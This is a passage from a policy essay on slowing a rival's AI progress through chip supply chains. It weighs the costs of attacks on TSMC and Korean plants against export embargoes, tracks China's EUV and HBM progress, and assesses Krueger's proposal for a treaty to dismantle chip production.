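a year, or about 2 to 3 percent of world output. Stockpiles would lower the figure, and knock-on effects on other industries would raise it. Rhodium Group calculates that companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, and calls this conservative. Michèle Flournoy, a former American defense official whom McKinney quotes, put the first-year cost of destroying TSMC at $2 trillion.

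The effect of losing Korean chips is harder to isolate, because Bloomberg's war scenario assumes both an 80 percent fall in South Korea's chip production and a 40 percent fall in all its manufacturing. A milder scenario, in which North Korea's government collapses and South Korean chip production falls by 20 percent, reduces world output by only 0.5 percent because plants elsewhere make up most of the loss. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but in 2026 memory makers have almost no spare capacity, so both scenarios probably underestimate the lost output.

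Losing only TSMC's packaging lines would cost far less. By the earlier estimate, it would eliminate about $250 billion of Nvidia's sales if recovery were quick. An attacker would also have to consider the chance of a wider war. If $D$ is the direct damage, $W$ the cost of a war and $p$ the chance that the attack starts one, then

$$\text{expected cost} = D + pW$$

If the direct damage $D$ is $0.25 trillion and the cost of a war $W$ is $10.6 trillion, a 10 percent chance of war adds more than $1 trillion to the expected cost, four times the direct damage. Even a 2.4 percent chance would double the expected cost. Because packaging serves mostly AI, the damage stays low if the attack does not lead to war, but an attack on Taiwan could very easily lead to one.

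### Whether a desperate state would accept the cost

Some people think the consequences rule out attacks on third countries. The attacker would be at war with the host country, and probably also with the United States or NATO, and would lose chips and customers that its own economy needs. China would also be attacking a supply chain it has long wanted to join or control.

Others reply that a state expecting a rival's superintelligence to dominate it would see a recession as the lesser evil. This view has some historical support. In 1941 Japan faced an American oil embargo that would gradually have crippled its military. It attacked the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies within a few weeks of one another, although some of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. Iran struck Gulf countries in 2026 even though this added to its enemies.

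However, both governments were already under severe pressure. Japan had been fighting in China for four years and wanted to capture the oil, and Iran was being bombed. Neither case shows that a state at peace would start a war to delay a technology its leaders might not yet believe in.

A desperate state would also need the attack to work in time. Stopping chip production does the most damage while the rival's project is still years from success, and at that stage China would probably not be frightened enough to fight several countries at once. The third-country objection is therefore strong for most of the period when these attacks would be useful.

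Taiwan is the main exception. China already claims the island and has prepared for a war over it, and it might hope that the United States would not fight. It could also stop exports with a blockade, without destroying plants it might later want. If China were going to use force against Taiwan anyway, slowing American AI would be an added benefit without requiring a separate war. China has no comparable opportunity in South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands or Germany, so a deliberate attack is probably much less likely to cut off memory or scanners than Taiwan's logic and packaging.

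## Whether embargoes or treaties could do the same without force

A government can keep chips from a rival without destroying any plants if the countries that host them stop the sales. The United States and its partners host nearly all of the supply chain for advanced AI chips, so Washington has tried for years to slow China's program with export controls. The controls have kept China well behind in lithography scanners and short of high-bandwidth memory, though American companies still legally sold it millions of weaker accelerators. China can't do the same to American AI because it doesn't control lithography tools, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory. A treaty could restrict both countries if both wanted one.

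The best-known argument that governments can control AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They point out that large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect, and that inspectors can count the chips, suppliers can withhold them, and very few companies can make them. Data, algorithms and stolen model weights are harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warn that hardware controls can invade privacy, concentrate power, and matter less as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips.

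### What a host government can refuse

Refusing to sell new scanners works about as slowly as destroying the plant that assembles them. Refusing to service scanners also affects the machines already installed. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training among the services that a ban would stop. It is unclear how soon this would affect Chinese fabs.

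Refusing to sell finished chips works at once, whereas deliveries would continue for about two months after a packaging line was lost. A ban on renting out chips in foreign data centers goes further, because it takes away compute that the rival is already using, which no attack on a chip plant can do.

Embargoes leak, but a leaky embargo can still cause a long delay. Take the rival from the earlier example, whose stock of compute would grow from 100 units to 625 in two years. If a share $f$ of the planned new chips still arrives, whether smuggled, made at home or legally bought, the rival's lag after two years is

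$$\text{lag} = 2 - \frac{\ln(1 + 5.25f)}{\ln 2.5} \text{ years}$$

If 30% of the chips get through, the rival is about 12 months behind. If half get through, it is about seven months behind, still more than Delaney's six-month yardstick.

### What the controls have achieved

The embargo on EUV scanners is the oldest and tightest. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV scanner to China, and export controls have kept all such scanners out of the country since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). China's most advanced production is still at 7 nanometers, which TSMC began producing in 2018, while TSMC is now at 2 nanometers.

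Controls on the older DUV machines have been much looser. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, and Low and colleagues note that it can still get one immersion model under Dutch controls. Immersion machines put a layer of water under the lens to focus the light more sharply. They can print 7-nanometer chips by exposing each fine layer several times. China's SMIC did this in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible.

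The United States imposed its restrictions on HBM in December 2024. They covered every type then in production and applied to South Korean memory because its makers rely on American technology. Samsung rushed 7 million stacks to China that month, which gave Chinese designers a large reserve. The restrictions also leave out memory already packaged with a processor, which falls under the rules for that processor, so every H200 that Nvidia legally sells to China brings HBM with it.

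For years, controls on finished accelerators let many chips through. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. About 2.7 million would be American chips modified to meet the export rules, and 1.9 million would be Huawei's. The estimate for American chips was probably too high, because Washington halted sales of one of the modified chips for part of 2025. China probably still got at least as many accelerators through legal imports as from its own industry.

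Far fewer chips now reach China legally. Washington allows H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making the chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. On December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

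Chinese labs have also used Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips going into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If that is right, the delay would be comparable to some of the delays estimated earlier for destroying plants.

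### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon tighten the controls further. In July lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. None of them was law as of December 4.

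The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.

The MATCH Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Negotiators have softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

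Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law if they stay in this year's bill. But last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain after a scandal over Huang's ties to China.

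The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act, which challenges the view that host governments will close the bottlenecks themselves. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise" and reports that the EU's trade commissioner also has serious concerns. Chinese state media has an interest in playing up the dispute, but the Dutch foreign ministry told Politico much the same. The Netherlands does limit sales to China, but it rejects Washington making the decision for it.

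The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is roughly everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026. ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said in April that other customers could replace some of the lost demand, according to Reuters' *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders* (2026). An embargo therefore costs the host country less during a boom, and allies may be less willing to maintain it in a slump.

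### Whether embargoes speed up Chinese scanners

Critics argue that the controls push China to develop its own supplies. Dassen said in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reports. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument because it stands to lose business, but the argument is plausible. A new scanner improves mainly through long use in a fab, and a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse one.

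Even so, after seven years without EUV scanners, China still does not have one that can make chips commercially. A Chinese team that included former ASML employees completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Envisioning's *Domestic Chip Lithography Prototype*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had not made any chips by August 2026. The target for making them was 2028, though 2030 looked more realistic. CSIS had earlier described reports that Huawei was aiming for EUV production in 2026, so the schedule appears to have slipped.

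In October the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it expects to mass-produce in three to five years, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML took eight years to get from one watt to the 250 needed for volume production, roughly doubling the power every year. At that pace, going from 15 watts to 250 would take about four years, so the startup's forecast for its light source is reasonable. But a scanner also needs mirrors, which took Zeiss 17 years to develop.

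Experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless and to attract funding. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, judging mainly from how long ASML took.

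Patel is more optimistic and predicts a pre-commercial Chinese EUV machine by 2030. The two forecasts may be close. ASML's machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. If China had one in 2030 and needed only half as long, commercial production would start in 2036 or 2037. China can study what ASML did and has enormous state funding, but it has to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

China is further along with DUV machines but makes very few. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered the first five domestic immersion systems and that Chinese chipmakers were testing them in July. James puts planned output at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML. At that rate, China would need 36 years to make as many DUV machines as it imported between 2021 and 2024. Output will surely rise, but Low and colleagues do not expect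 domestic machines to produce 7-nanometer chips on a large scale until the mid-2030s.

Chinese researchers have also outlined a way to make chips below 3 nanometers without EUV, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Even if it works, every wafer would need more time on the immersion scanners that China can't yet make in quantity.

### Memory, packaging and the current limit

China is closer to replacing foreign HBM. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, was producing small quantities of HBM3E by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. HBM3E, which Nvidia uses in its B300, is one generation behind the newest HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that in late October CXMT planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about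 70 percent at SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

A rough calculation shows how much those yields matter. If CXMT's share of the world's DRAM wafers equals its 9 percent share of DRAM revenue, and it puts the same fraction of them into HBM as the rest of the industry does, then with a yield of 25 percent instead of SK Hynix's 70, it would make about 3 percent of the world's HBM. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute and could not maintain that share with CXMT's memory alone, though it nearly could if CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield.

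Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics can join logic and memory on an interposer, which needs only older lithography machines. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many accelerators they can package.

Memory is probably the current limit on Chinese AI chip output. The Information calls it a key constraint on the country's AI processors. CXMT has decided to start production even though most of its chips fail, which also suggests that buyers are desperate. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage.

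The evidence isn't conclusive, because Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November, so Huawei may be using up stockpiled parts or buying from an undisclosed supplier. If that supply is large, the limit is already logic chips, which depend on imported DUV scanners. If not, logic will probably become the limit once CXMT's yields improve. The embargo on memory may therefore matter for only a few more years, and the one on scanners for at least a decade.

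### What China can withhold

China's best material for an embargo of its own is rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, polishing powders and the protective coatings inside chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon stopped for lack of magnets. That October it announced that it would also review rare-earth exports for advanced chipmaking case by case, then suspended the plan for a year after talks with the United States.

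A Chinese ban on rare earth exports would be a poor way to stop American AI in particular. Chipmakers use small amounts and can afford almost any price, so they would probably outbid other buyers, as they did for helium in 2026. They could also store several years' supply cheaply. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would run short much sooner. The ban would work mainly by doing so much damage to other industries that Washington might relax its chip controls to end it.

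To reduce American compute directly, China would have to use force, most likely against Taiwan, or persuade the United States to accept limits on both sides.

### Krueger's proposal to dismantle chip production

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed the most drastic version of such limits, an agreement among governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger presents this as a way to avoid both letting anyone use dangerous AI and having governments spy on everyone to prevent it. The factories that matter are few and mostly in the United States and allied countries, so those governments could close them fairly easily if they wanted to. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead.

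The agreement would give countries ways to check on one another. Governments would compensate the companies involved and buy back chips that are missing from official records, perhaps at well above their value. Sastry, Heim and colleagues rely on the same features of the supply chain, but they want governments to oversee AI computing rather than abolish it.

Most of the output of leading-edge fabs goes into products other than AI hardware. Krueger argues that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would deprive consumers of little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. That is much too optimistic if it means closing those fabs. Closing only the CoWoS and HBM stacking lines would stop most accelerator production and spare nearly everything else. But designers could then build AI chips with ordinary memory, as they might after an attack on packaging, so inspectors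 would have to watch the fabs for such chips, or the agreement would have to limit what the fabs may print.

Another objection is that some country would cheat. Krueger answers that data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments could also monitor people who used to work in the industry, which would affect far fewer people than mass surveillance. CSIS is less confident and suggests that China could disguise a large cluster's power use as that of an existing industrial site, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. Chip production is probably much easier to check than data centers. At least until China can make its own scanners, a secret leading-edge fab would need dozens of them from a company that knows where it sent each one.

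Chips already installed are harder to deal with. Krueger would buy them back but accepts that the buyback would miss some, and warns that the task grows as chips spread and improve. At the recent rate of growth, waiting a year would mean removing two and a half times as much computing power. Buying back one year of Nvidia's data center output at the original price would cost about $430 billion at the current rate of sales. That is less than a quarter of the $2 trillion that Flournoy estimated TSMC's destruction would cost in the first year, and the payments would go to the companies and countries that bear the loss.

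Krueger argues for acting early because governments frightened by a sudden AI disaster might otherwise bomb data centers and risk a world war. But they may not agree to give up such a valuable industry until they are that frightened.

### Embargo, treaty and attack compared

| | Embargo | Treaty | Attack on plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect on the rival's compute | At once for finished or rented chips, years for scanners | After negotiations that could take years | About two months for packaging, more than a year for scanners |
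| How long it lasts | A few years for memory, perhaps two decades for EUV scanners | As long as the parties comply | Two to four years for most of the losses considered here |
| How easily it can be reversed | Within weeks or months | Quickly for a production halt, over years for dismantled fabs | Only by rebuilding |
| Who must cooperate | The host countries | Both rivals and the host countries | Nobody |

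For the United States, an embargo is better than an attack in nearly every way. The EUV embargo has already lasted, without a war, longer than the world would probably need to recover from losing its only maker of EUV optics. The embargo's main weakness is political, since a president can trade it away, a company can lobby against it, and an ally can refuse to join.

Because an embargo is reversible, a government can also impose it early, on weaker evidence. If a program turns out to be harmless, the United States can apologize and lift its restrictions on sales to that program.

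An embargo can still lead to war, as the American oil embargo on Japan did in 1941. The danger would probably be greatest if the controls worked so well that China expected to fall behind permanently, while the plants supplying the United States were in Taiwan, which China claims. A treaty would reduce that danger because it would slow both countries. In treaty talks, the United States could offer to sell China some of the embargoed chips or machines in return for inspections and limits on both sides.
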